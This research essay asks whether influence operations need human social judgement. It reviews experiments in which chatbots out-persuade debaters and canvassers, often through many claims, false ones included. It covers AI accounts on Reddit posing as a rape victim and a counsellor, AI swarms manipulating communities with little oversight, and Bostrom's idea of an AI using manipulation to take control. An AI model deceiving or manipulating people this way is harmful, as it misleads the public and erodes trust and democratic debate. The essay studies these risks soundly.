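# Whether influence operations and alliance-building need human social judgement

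## What the question asks, and how influence is measured

In an influence operation, people try to sway opinion or politics while hiding who they are or what they intend. *The Breakout Scale* (Ben Nimmo, 2020) defined such operations as efforts to influence public debate and decision-making "that rely in part or in whole on covert activity". A party that campaigns openly under its own name is not running one, even if its leaflets are misleading. The best-known operator is probably the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian organisation in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans on social media around the 2016 US election.

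In an alliance, parties with partly different interests support one another, though any of them could defect. Alliances need not be secret, but they can form part of an influence operation, as one did in 2016. Russian military intelligence stole thousands of emails from the Democratic National Committee, the governing body of the US Democratic Party. It invented a "hacktivist" to release them and pitched the material to individual journalists. WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, then wrote to the invented hacktivist and offered to host further leaks, arguing that they would have far more effect that way. This arrangement fits the definition of an alliance because each side had something the other wanted and either could have withdrawn.

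Many people take it that such work depends on a human skill: reading particular people, winning their trust and judging when to press. Whether a machine could do it is hard to say while "it" stays in one piece. The work involves at least seven tasks:

- choosing whom to approach, whether a voter, a journalist or a possible ally;
- making content, such as posts, articles, pictures and letters;
- reaching people, which takes accounts, followers, willing editors or money;
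- persuading in conversation, where the other person answers back;
- building trust over time;
- securing commitments, such as a donation, a vote or a promise of support;
- judging whether an ally will keep them.

An influence operation can need little new content and still require choices about whom to approach. In the 2016 leak, the operators hardly had to make any content because the emails were genuine, but they did have to decide which journalists to try. Much of their reach came from an organisation that approached them.

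### Social judgement and standing

Social judgement and standing can each make a person good at influence and alliance-building. Social judgement is the ability to read what particular people want, believe and will do, and to choose words, timing and partners accordingly. Standing is what makes a person worth trusting apart from skill: a real identity, a record, relationships, and something to lose. Patients may believe a family doctor of twenty years even if she is a clumsy talker. A confidence trickster reads people very well but has no standing, so he has to fake it. A machine could likewise have the skill without the standing.

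The economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne encountered this distinction when they revisited their own forecast. In 2013 they had estimated that 47% of jobs were exposed to automation, and they had counted work that needs social intelligence among the safe kinds. A decade later, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, they partly revised that view. They wrote that chatbots could now do much that had required human social intelligence, and that Walmart was already using AI to negotiate prices with vendors. They still thought long-standing relationships and in-person dealings needed people. In their example, Amazon gives Nestlé a human account manager and leaves smaller contracts to AI.

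They give two kinds of reasons for the part they kept. The first is that language models (the programs behind chatbots) make things up, and that bigger models would not soon fix this. This is a matter of skill, so a better model can overturn it. The second is that a model has no body and no shared history with the client. This is a matter of standing, which greater skill does not change. The distinction matters because a campaign that needs a person only to sign the letter does not need that person's judgement.

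Operators can also fake a reputation. Jessica Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes a Russia-linked institute, exposed in 2026, that listed real scholars as its experts without their knowledge. Few people saw its posts, but OpenAI thought the operation notable because its institutional structure could manufacture authority over time, as Avcıoğlu (2026) reported in *OpenAI shuts down Russia-linked ChatGPT accounts over ‘covert influence campaign’*.

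### People remain necessary

One view is that machines change little because content was never the bottleneck. In May 2024, when OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts linked to five covert operations, Nimmo, by then an investigator at the company, said the operators had new technology but still faced "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it" (Michigan Public, *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations*). He was describing a problem of distribution, since an operator who can generate text still has to get it in front of people in a way that seems credible. Because it requires credibility, distribution in this sense includes much of what standing provides.

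In *Misinformation reloaded*, the communication and cognition researchers Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that fears of generative AI making misinformation more plentiful, better made and more personal were all overblown. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown* summarises some of their reasons. Polished content can work against a producer who wants to look authentic. Generative AI does little to change the infrastructure for targeting individual users. And most people who receive a targeted message ignore it.

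In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded that AI did not have the large effects on the 2024 elections that others had predicted, and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed whatever it contributed. Among the reasons they give are the "inherent challenges of mass persuasion", which remain however much the text improves.

OpenAI's 2026 findings are similar. In October it published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about one Russian and one Iranian campaign. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI found that efforts to place false stories in established news outlets appeared to reach more people than those using fake social media accounts. AI-generated fakes made up a minority of the Russian operators' work.

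This evidence is limited because it comes from operations that somebody caught, and much of it from a company reporting on misuse of its own product. Even if reaching people is the main difficulty, it does not follow that operators need human social judgement to do it, because reach can also come from money or from a politician happening to repeat a story. Nimmo, like Simon and his co-authors, argues that attention is scarce even when text is easy to produce, and neither case rests on a claim that machines cannot read people. The stronger thesis, that influence needs people because it needs their judgement, also requires the premise that reaching an audience depends on that judgement.

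### Machines can do the social work

The opposite position has an older, speculative version and a newer one based on experiments. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed social manipulation among the capabilities that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, adds that an AI without this skill might develop it if it were good enough at AI research. A participant in the group suggested that an AI with extreme powers of manipulation could get human researchers to help it with everything else. These arguments give a reason to think a machine could in principle acquire social skill, but they concern a hypothetical system and provide no evidence about any machine that existed.

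Bostrom also co-wrote a more immediate warning with 21 others. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes "swarms" of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps. The agents would keep persistent identities, coordinate with one another and adapt to the people they meet, with little human oversight. They could map social networks, pick out vulnerable communities and win followers there with tailored appeals. Of the tasks listed above, the agents would choose the targets, reach them and do much of the trust-building.

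Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional, and the evidence so far justifies their caution. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of African information systems, finds that the components of AI swarms are already emerging, but it finds no proof that anyone has widely deployed fully autonomous ones. Under its definition, people who use generative AI to run many accounts are conducting an AI-assisted operation, which may fall well short of a swarm.

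In the IRA's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. This finding is compatible with two readings. A sceptic can see it as the usual result of mass persuasion. Schroeder and colleagues take it as a sign of the limits of human labour, since people are expensive and slow and can test only so many variations, and they expect AI to lift those limits.

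Experiments on persuasion give the second position its best support. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 participants. Further training aimed at persuasion raised a model's persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Personalising the message to the individual mattered less. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers.

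These results fit Bostrom's picture less well than they first appear to. Of the factors Hackenburg and colleagues varied in 2025, personalisation comes closest to reading a particular person, but it did not account for most of the models' persuasive power. They attribute the gains to the models' ability to find and use information quickly. So a machine might win arguments without reading anybody especially well. In that case, some kinds of influence would not need human social judgement, because they would need little social judgement at all.

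The persuasion researchers also concede a fair amount to the sceptics. Persuaders and listeners in the 2026 experiments were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI's advantage may not hold against people the audience already knows and trusts. They add that verification systems may stop AI from reaching its intended targets, and that how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is, which is close to Nimmo's view.

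### Measuring persuasion: the effect against a control group

Experimenters measure persuasion by asking people how far they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation. The raw change is not the persuasive effect. People give slightly different answers when someone asks them twice, and sitting through any conversation may nudge them. Researchers therefore assign some participants at random to a control conversation that contains no persuasion. In the 2026 experiments this was a chat with an AI about a neutral topic. The persuasive effect is then the difference between two averages:

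effect = average agreement after the persuasive conversation − average agreement after the control conversation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every group starts at an average of 50. The control group ends at 51, and the group that talked to a chatbot ends at 60. The chatbot's effect is 9 percentage points, because the control group rose by one point without it. If a third group talks to a human persuader and ends at 56, the human's effect is 5 points and the chatbot's lead is 4. Real groups rarely start exactly level, so Hackenburg and colleagues use a regression that adjusts for each person's starting answer and for the issue under discussion. They report a 95% confidence interval around each estimate. If the interval around a lead includes zero, the experiment does not establish that the lead exists.

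An effect of 9 points is an average change, not the share of people who changed their minds. Everyone might have moved by 9 points, or one person in ten by 90. The number also describes a single task, persuading in conversation, under favourable conditions. The experimenters paid people to take part, and the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, so nobody had to win their attention first. The immediate figure also doesn't show how long the change lasts. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants months later, they found that most of it had gone.

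### Measuring spread: the Breakout Scale

Investigators studying influence operations outside the laboratory usually have no control group. They rarely know what an operation was trying to achieve, they tend to find it when it is already running, and opinion on a subject such as the war in Syria has many causes. For live operations, Nimmo therefore measures how content spreads instead of how attitudes change. Content has to reach a community before it can change anyone's mind there, and an observer can follow it from one community to the next. Nimmo calls the place where operators plant their content the insertion point. A breakout occurs when people outside the operation spread the content from there into a new community. The Breakout Scale sorts operations into six categories by how far their content has spread.

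| Category | What has happened | An example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The content stays on one platform, in the community where it started | A Polish Twitter campaign in 2017 produced 15,000 tweets within minutes and died within a couple of hours |
| 2 | The content spreads on one platform, or sits on several without spreading | The pro-Beijing network "Spamouflage Dragon" had hundreds of accounts on three platforms, and only its own accounts reacted |
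| 3 | The content spreads on several platforms, but mainstream media have not picked it up | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the press reported it |
| 4 | Mainstream media carry it | Reuters briefly reported a false story about Qatar's World Cup from a fake Iranian-run website |
| 5 | A celebrity or prominent politician repeats it | Donald Trump repeated a debunked claim about Google that the Russian outlet Sputnik had promoted |
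| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence | The leaked Democratic emails led the party's chairwoman to resign |

A category describes an operation at one moment. The IRA was at the top of the scale in 2016, but by October 2019 it was confined to a single platform with limited spread. Hostile coverage also counts as a breakout because it introduces the content to new people.

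A high category also doesn't prove that an operation succeeded. In May 2016 the IRA organised two opposing rallies in Houston from about 5,500 miles away, and the invitation to one encouraged people to bring guns, which puts the operation in Category 6. Fewer than a dozen people came to the anti-Muslim rally and about 60 to the counter-protest, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo admits that outsiders can't tell whether the operators achieved their aims without knowing what those aims were.

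The scale provides little evidence about social judgement. An operation may reach Category 4 because someone chose the right journalist and wrote her the right email, or because a tired editor embedded the wrong tweet. The scale is even worse at measuring slow work. An operator whose invented personas spent a year befriending forty local activists on one platform would score a 1 if the messages never spread further. In April 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, called for new ways to assess operations built on relationships and on joining communities, and *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* takes up that call.

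## Chatbots against champion debaters and professional canvassers

Researchers have compared people and machines more directly on persuasive conversation than on any other part of influence work. Probably the most demanding comparison is the 2026 set of experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a team mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They recruited skilled persuaders and paid them to win. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people, and they registered their plans for each experiment before collecting data.

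The first three experiments measured each participant's agreement with one of ten statements about British policy. A web application connected each participant at random to a persuading chatbot, to a human persuader who was online at the time, or to the neutral control chat. The pair alternated typed messages for two to ten turns. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person. The persuading chatbots ran on six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The team instructed them all to persuade by giving information, which had worked best in its 2025 experiments.

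### The people the chatbots faced

The researchers compared chatbots with skilled persuaders as well as ordinary people, which matters because a machine can look impressive against people who have no particular talent or aren't trying. The ordinary people were 132 members of the public from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. The researchers also held a three-week tournament in which 1,154 members of the public competed to persuade others, and invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment. The 56 competitive debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they included four world champions and eleven continental champions. The debaters voted on which policy statements to argue for. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations each in their careers.

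Tournament winners, debaters and canvassers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their effect as a fraction of the AI's. A debater who matched the AI would have earned £15 per conversation, but debaters in the first experiment averaged about £8.50.

Forty-three debaters came back for the second experiment after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how much each of their conversations had persuaded the other person. They could also pick any point in an old transcript and see what the AI would have written instead.

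| Persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners (87) | £24 | 4 days' notice and about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters (56) | £30 | 3 weeks' notice, 8 hours of paid research and about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters (43) | £30 | The same, plus the first experiment and 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
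| Professional canvassers (19) | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All five leads are well above zero. For the elite debaters, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.1 to 6.1 points. The coached debaters' figure comes from a calculation that compares each group only with the AI in its own experiment. By that calculation, the gap was 6.0 points before coaching, so it narrowed by about two points, not the half a point the table suggests. The debaters' own improvement, about one point, was too small to distinguish from chance.

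Averages might hide a few gifted individuals, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each persuader, counting the coached debaters twice. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's. The highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's. This method pulls individual estimates towards the group average, but the researchers reached the same conclusion without that adjustment. Three persuaders then came out nominally ahead of the AI, but about 16 would have done so by chance if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI.

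### Why the chatbots won

The chatbots wrote 294 words a reply and began answering in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that the chatbots led because they could produce more text in a given time. Faster, longer replies allow more factual claims, and conversations with more claims may be more persuasive. If so, chatbots limited to the debaters' speed and reply length should lose their lead.

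They tested this in the second experiment by slowing one group of chatbots down. Each message waited about 92 seconds, and the researchers aimed for debater-length replies. Delays are easy to impose, but language models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the team reset the instruction every day:

today's target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of conversations already collected. In an invented example, debaters average 54 words and a model has averaged 64 by the halfway point. The target for the second half is then (54 − 32) / 0.5, or 44 words, which brings the overall average back to 54. The slowed chatbots ended up averaging 55 words.

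When the chatbots were slowed, they made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.6. Conversations with the slowed chatbots had as many turns as those with the fast ones, so longer conversations do not explain the original lead.

Participants' ratings of their partners fit this account fairly well. Slowing the chatbots lowered ratings for strength of argument and for how much people had learned by about 12 points each on a 100-point scale. Ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell by roughly half as much. The drop in feeling understood suggests that a long, prompt reply can itself make people feel understood.

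Claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation, was also correlated with persuasion across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, and accounted for 89% of the variation in their effects. This correlation doesn't establish causation, because the groups differed in many other ways. The 2025 experiments provide stronger evidence, because Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models' instructions, and the instructions that produced denser conversations also produced more persuasive ones. Random assignment means the link can't have arisen only because persuadable people drew more facts out of the models, but the instructions could also have changed the conversations in other ways.

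Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why making more claims is more persuasive, but their data cannot distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little. People might take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that sways a particular person. If the last explanation is right, making many claims partly replaces social judgement, because a machine with time for 37 claims hardly needs to guess which will work on the listener, as a debater with time for only a handful must.

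The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were barely more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of the claims were false. In commentary that appears in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, the psychologist Tom Stafford argues that persuasion by facts is good news about human reasonableness. He is right that people responded to reasons and that nothing in the results points to a hidden psychological trick, but they responded about as readily to false reasons, which is a difficulty for his argument.

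### What the tie implies about social judgement

If a persuader's success depends on how much he says and how well he fits it to the listener, the fast chatbots' victory doesn't show how good they were at the fitting, because they said so much more. The comparison is more informative when the chatbots have to write at human length and speed. If they had been making up for poor reading of people with volume, they should then have lost, and if they read people better than the debaters did, they should have stayed ahead. They tied with debaters who had been through about 25 practice and competition conversations and a day of coaching. The natural reading is that, at equal throughput, the chatbots' social skill was about equal to the debaters'.

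I think that reading is roughly right, but it needs a qualification that favours the humans.

The researchers equalised words and waiting times, but the number of claims still differed. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, a rise of 54%, which implies an increase from about three claims to between four and five. The slowed chatbots still made about 12, and their conversations ran longer, at 6.4 turns against 4.7. If only the number of claims mattered, the chatbots should still have won. They only drew level, which suggests that the debaters persuaded more per claim.

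A regression by Hackenburg and colleagues bears on this. Leaving out the usual adjustments, it has the form:

agreement afterwards = b × log(claims) + c × (1 if the persuader is human, 0 if not)

The logarithm means that going from 3 claims to 6 counts as much as going from 12 to 24. The human advantage at an equal number of claims is c. When the data exclude the slowed chatbots, c is −0.9 points, which slightly favours the chatbots. When the data include them, c is +1.4 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 3.0. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Debaters may have been slightly better at choosing claims to suit each person, but if so, the greater number of claims the chatbots made outweighed that advantage.

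The persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. This partly answers the objection that debaters might be the wrong people to test because they are trained to argue rather than to draw people out. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the AI's lead over them was 6.0 points. The persuaders chose their own approach, so some may have turned to stories when the facts were failing. Still, if sympathetic listening were very effective in this setting, the results would probably show some sign of it.

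The researchers also found little variation in talent within each group. They detected no differences in persuasiveness among the elite debaters, though with about 18 conversations per debater they would have missed small ones. Tournament winners beat random laypeople by about 2.5 points, so some people are better at this than others. But the winners also had more practice and more money at stake, and claim density predicted differences among human persuaders too.

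Tailoring a message to its reader is perhaps the most direct test of whether understanding people helps to persuade them. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) experimentally compared generic messages from a language model with customised messages and interactive conversation on controversial American political issues. Neither was clearly more persuasive than the generic message. Together with the small gains from personalisation in the 2025 experiments, this suggests that knowing a few facts about a stranger adds little to a short political argument. None of these experiments tested how much the far greater knowledge of a friend or long-standing colleague would help.

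### Other experiments, and why older ones found a draw

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) also supports the idea that chatbots persuade with information. In its experiments, chatbots argued for a candidate in the 2024 US presidential election and in the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The American experiment had 2,306 participants, and a conversation moved support by around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, roughly four times the average effect of a political advertisement, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025).

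These effects are much smaller than the roughly 13 points that chatbots achieved on British policy statements. Most people probably hold firmer views about Donald Trump than about a policy they seldom consider. Lin and colleagues' results suggest the same, since the effects reached double figures for a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. The AI shifted participants' views even though, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes, they knew it would try to persuade them.

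Of the 27 rhetorical strategies Lin and colleagues examined in the conversations, supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of success, while emotional appeals were rarer and less persuasive. David Rand, a senior author, said in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that the models work by "providing many factual claims that support their side". Rand was also a senior author of the 2025 experiments on 707 issues, so the two sets of results are not fully independent. Lin and colleagues also did not test human persuaders, so their work supports the mechanism but does not show whether chatbots or humans are more persuasive.

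In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used human persuaders and paid them for results. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions while a chat partner tried to steer them towards one of the answers to each question. On average, the partner pushed the wrong answer on half of the questions. Participants earned money for correct answers, so they had a reason to resist bad advice.

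People went along with the chatbot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 67.5% of the time and with human persuaders 59.9% of the time. The chatbot's lead was about 3 percentage points when it steered people towards right answers and about 10 when it steered them towards wrong ones, but people accepted its wrong answers less than half the time.

Liu and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that the model expressed more conviction than people did. Hackenburg and colleagues checked this in their own data and found that their chatbots used fewer intensifying words than the humans, though they also hedged less. Adjusting for such language did not reduce the AI's lead. Confidence may matter more in a quiz, where a participant often has nothing else to judge an answer by, than in an argument about policy.

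In 2019 IBM's Project Debater, a system built for debating, lost a public debate on preschool subsidies to Harish Natarajan, a former European champion. According to *Gradual disempowerment from AI in competitive debating*, an essay by a former competitive debater, support for the machine's side fell from 79% to 62% of the audience, although most of the audience thought the machine had given them richer content. The essayist thinks Natarajan framed and organised his facts better. More recently, in *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), a general-purpose model, Llama 3.1 405B, won 51.2% of its debates against 20 experienced debaters. Raters scored the model higher than the humans for clarity and confidence, and about the same for evidence and for how convincing it was.

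*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) reports the most systematic of the contrary findings. It pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference in persuasiveness between people and language models, with a gap of 0.02 standard deviations. The search for studies ran only up to May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so their age explains some of the contrast.

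The form of the experiments may explain more. In seven of the twelve comparisons people read a single finished message, and in five of those the message was under 200 words long. A chatbot gains nothing from its speed in that format, and little from its capacity to write at length, so the throughput account would predict a draw. This explanation is tentative, because Hölbling and colleagues found no significant effect of the form of the exchange on its own, though they had few studies. The results also varied a good deal between studies, so the average of nearly zero does not mean that the two sides were level in every study.

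### From agreement to action

Campaigns usually want people to act, not just to change their answers on a scale. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which chatbots asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, the conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

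The chatbot versions that changed the most minds were not the ones that collected the most signatures. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, there was almost no correlation between the two effects (0.05). How much people said they had learned correlated closely with how far their attitudes moved, but not detectably with whether they signed. Of the eight strategies compared in the second experiment, the one based on information about the issue was among the best for attitudes and the worst for signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

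The mismatch has a sensible explanation. The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who had not supported the cause, and produced signatures mainly among people who already had, who needed prompting to act more than they needed further facts.

The best strategy for signatures, at 23.7 points, let the model choose among all the techniques and combine them during the conversation. Choosing a technique to suit the person is a form of social judgement, so judgement may have helped. But the strategy beat the best single technique by only 2.5 points, and having more techniques to draw on could also explain the gain. The petition experiments had no human persuaders, so they can't show whether a person would have chosen better.

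The fourth experiment against experts compared a chatbot with professional canvassers and measured donations instead of signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The chatbot, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to explain what a donation achieves.

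The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence in the pound compared with a neutral conversation, and the chatbot raised them by 21.3 pence. The chatbot's advantage over the canvassers was larger in how much people gave than in whether they gave at all. The share of people who donated anything was 6.0 points higher with the chatbot, and those who donated gave 12.9 pence more on average. Participants also rated the chatbot as more empathetic than the canvassers, but these ratings are weak evidence about empathy because people who have just given money may think well of whoever asked for it.

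The donation experiment did not include a slowed chatbot, so it cannot show whether throughput explains this result as well. The explanation for attitudes may not carry over to donations, given how poorly information about the issue did with petitions. The charity, Save the Children, was also well known and had a long record. It could supply whatever trust the request needed, so neither the canvasser nor the chatbot needed any standing of their own.

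### What remained months later

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again for a follow-up they had not preregistered. In the attitude experiments, 2,782 people rated their statements again, five to ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's remaining lead was 1.5 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.4.

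About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus. Those who had talked to the chatbot or to a canvasser did not give detectably more than the control group.

The small effect that remained ten months later suggests that some of the change was real, since somebody who moved a slider to please the experimenters would have little reason to keep it there. Still, a single conversation has very little lasting effect on opinion. The obvious remedy would be to talk to people repeatedly, but nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

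Liu and colleagues found that the chatbot's influence declined over the course of their quiz, while the human persuaders' did not. They link the decline to participants discovering that the AI was unreliable. This was unusually easy to discover because half the advice in the quiz was bad, and a political campaigner's claims would seldom be checked so quickly. Still, the result suggests that a chatbot's advantage in a first conversation may not last over repeated conversations, where trust may matter more than the number of claims.

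### Text, strangers and paid attention

People speak much faster than they type, so a spoken conversation would remove some of the chatbots' advantage in how much they can say in a given time. Tone of voice or a sympathetic face might help the human further. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this but cite two findings that should lower expectations. Political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than the same messages in text, and adding skilled, non-judgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive.

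The rules also slowed the humans down. To keep out AI-generated text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and persuaders could not start typing while they waited for a reply. A real campaign worker could paste in a prepared paragraph containing a dozen facts. If the throughput account is right, this would close part of the gap, so 4 or 5 points may overstate the AI's lead over a well-equipped professional.

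A more serious limit is that the persuaders were strangers to the people they tried to persuade and did not have days to build trust. The experiments are therefore a good test of skill, because neither humans nor chatbots could rely on trust they had already earned. But they leave out existing relationships, which are the advantage a person is most likely to have over a machine. Texts between friends, for instance, can be unusually effective at getting people to vote.

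The AI's lead held in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, but all the participants were willing to discuss policy with an unknown partner for about £12 an hour. A chatbot can make 37 claims in a conversation only if the other person stays long enough.

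## Persuading people outside the laboratory: a Reddit forum and the 2026 US campaigns

Outside the laboratory, a persuader has to find people who will listen without being paid. A research team found them on a Reddit forum where members ask others to argue with them, and secretly posted AI-written comments there. In 2026, American campaigns let chatbots answer text messages from voters. Their task was harder because most of those voters had not asked to be contacted.

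### AI comments on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a forum with almost four million members, someone posts an opinion and others try to change it. Every direct reply has to challenge the opinion in some way. A poster who reconsiders or modifies the view because of a comment awards that comment a "delta", so the forum keeps a public record of who persuaded whom.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich commented on 1,061 posts through accounts that looked like ordinary members. The researchers have stayed anonymous, but they described the work in a draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of reply:

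- generic, where the language models saw only the post's title and text;
- personalised, where they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, as guessed by another model from the poster's last 100 posts and comments;
- community-aligned, where the reply came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

Software did nearly all the work on each post. One model screened out posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023. For each remaining post, the system produced 16 candidate replies, and a model acting as judge picked a winner through a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account then posted the winning reply, usually after waiting about 15 minutes. The researchers wrote no comments, though one researcher checked each comment for harmful or unethical content.

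| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval | Rank among regular commenters | Rank among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% | 99th percentile | 98th percentile |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% | 98th | 96th |
| AI, community-aligned | 9% | 5–14% | 88th | 75th |
| Human members | 3% | 2–3% | | |

Regular commenters here are people who posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. The experts among them had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

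### How far to trust the comparison with people

The researchers randomised posts among the three AI conditions but had no randomised human group. The human figure covers everyone who commented, including people who wrote one quick sentence and left, whereas each AI comment had been selected over 15 alternatives. The draft's claim that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people therefore compares selected AI comments with average human ones. The percentile ranks are fairer because they exclude occasional visitors, and the AI still did very well on them. The researchers also say that the results held after they adjusted for how soon each comment appeared, which matters because the models answered quickly.

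The researchers also dropped more than half of their cases, going from 1,061 posts to 478, because the posts were later deleted. If unimpressed posters deleted their posts more often, the remaining cases overstate the AI's success. As a rough bound, if the three groups were about equal in size and no deleted post had produced a delta, the AI's overall rate would fall from about 15% to under 7%. That is still more than twice the human rate, though deletions may have inflated the human rate too.

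The Decoder gives different totals, 1,783 AI comments and 137 deltas, or about 8 deltas per 100 comments. The comment total probably includes follow-up replies within a thread. In the draft's figure for humans, a direct reply and all the replies that followed from it count as one attempt, so the two rates are not comparable.

A delta is also a fairly generous measure of persuasion. Members can award one for a point they had missed and still keep roughly the same view. They came to the forum wanting to be challenged, and nobody checked their views months later.

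The comparison among the AI conditions is better evidence, since it rests on random assignment. The success rate was about one percentage point higher when the AI was given details such as the poster's age and politics, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. This agrees with Hackenburg and Tappin, who found that personalisation had a small effect. But even the generic replies drew on posts in which people explained what they believed and why, which is most of what a good debater would want to know. The result therefore suggests only that a demographic profile adds little once people have explained their views, not that understanding people is useless for persuading them.

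The results for the community-aligned replies are harder to interpret. These replies imitated comments that had succeeded on the forum, and they worked about half as well as replies that simply answered the post. Knowing a community's manners may be of little help, or the difference may come from the models, since the community-aligned replies came from a specially trained version of GPT-4o while the other two conditions drew on three models. The forum's moderators raised a similar objection to the design.

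### Invented people

The AI accounts also used false identities. The moderators' notice to members (CMV Mod Team, 2025, in *META*) lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who received poor care in a foreign hospital.

These personas make it hard to treat the experiment as a test of persuasive skill. Personal experience of the issue under discussion gives a commenter credibility, and the models invented that experience. Since the researchers did not randomise which comments included an invented biography, there is no way to tell how many deltas were due to the arguments and how many to the biographies.

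Pretending to be the same sort of person as the poster may have done little to make the accounts more persuasive. Eight experiments in *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) suggest this. Pretending to have relevant experience is different, because a victim's account of an assault, if true, is evidence about assault.

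According to the draft, no member suggested during the experiment that an AI had written the comments, and the accounts collected over 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation. But Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of a news report, says that automated spam filters eventually hid the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts. The models could pass as people in conversation and still have trouble keeping the accounts they needed to reach anyone.

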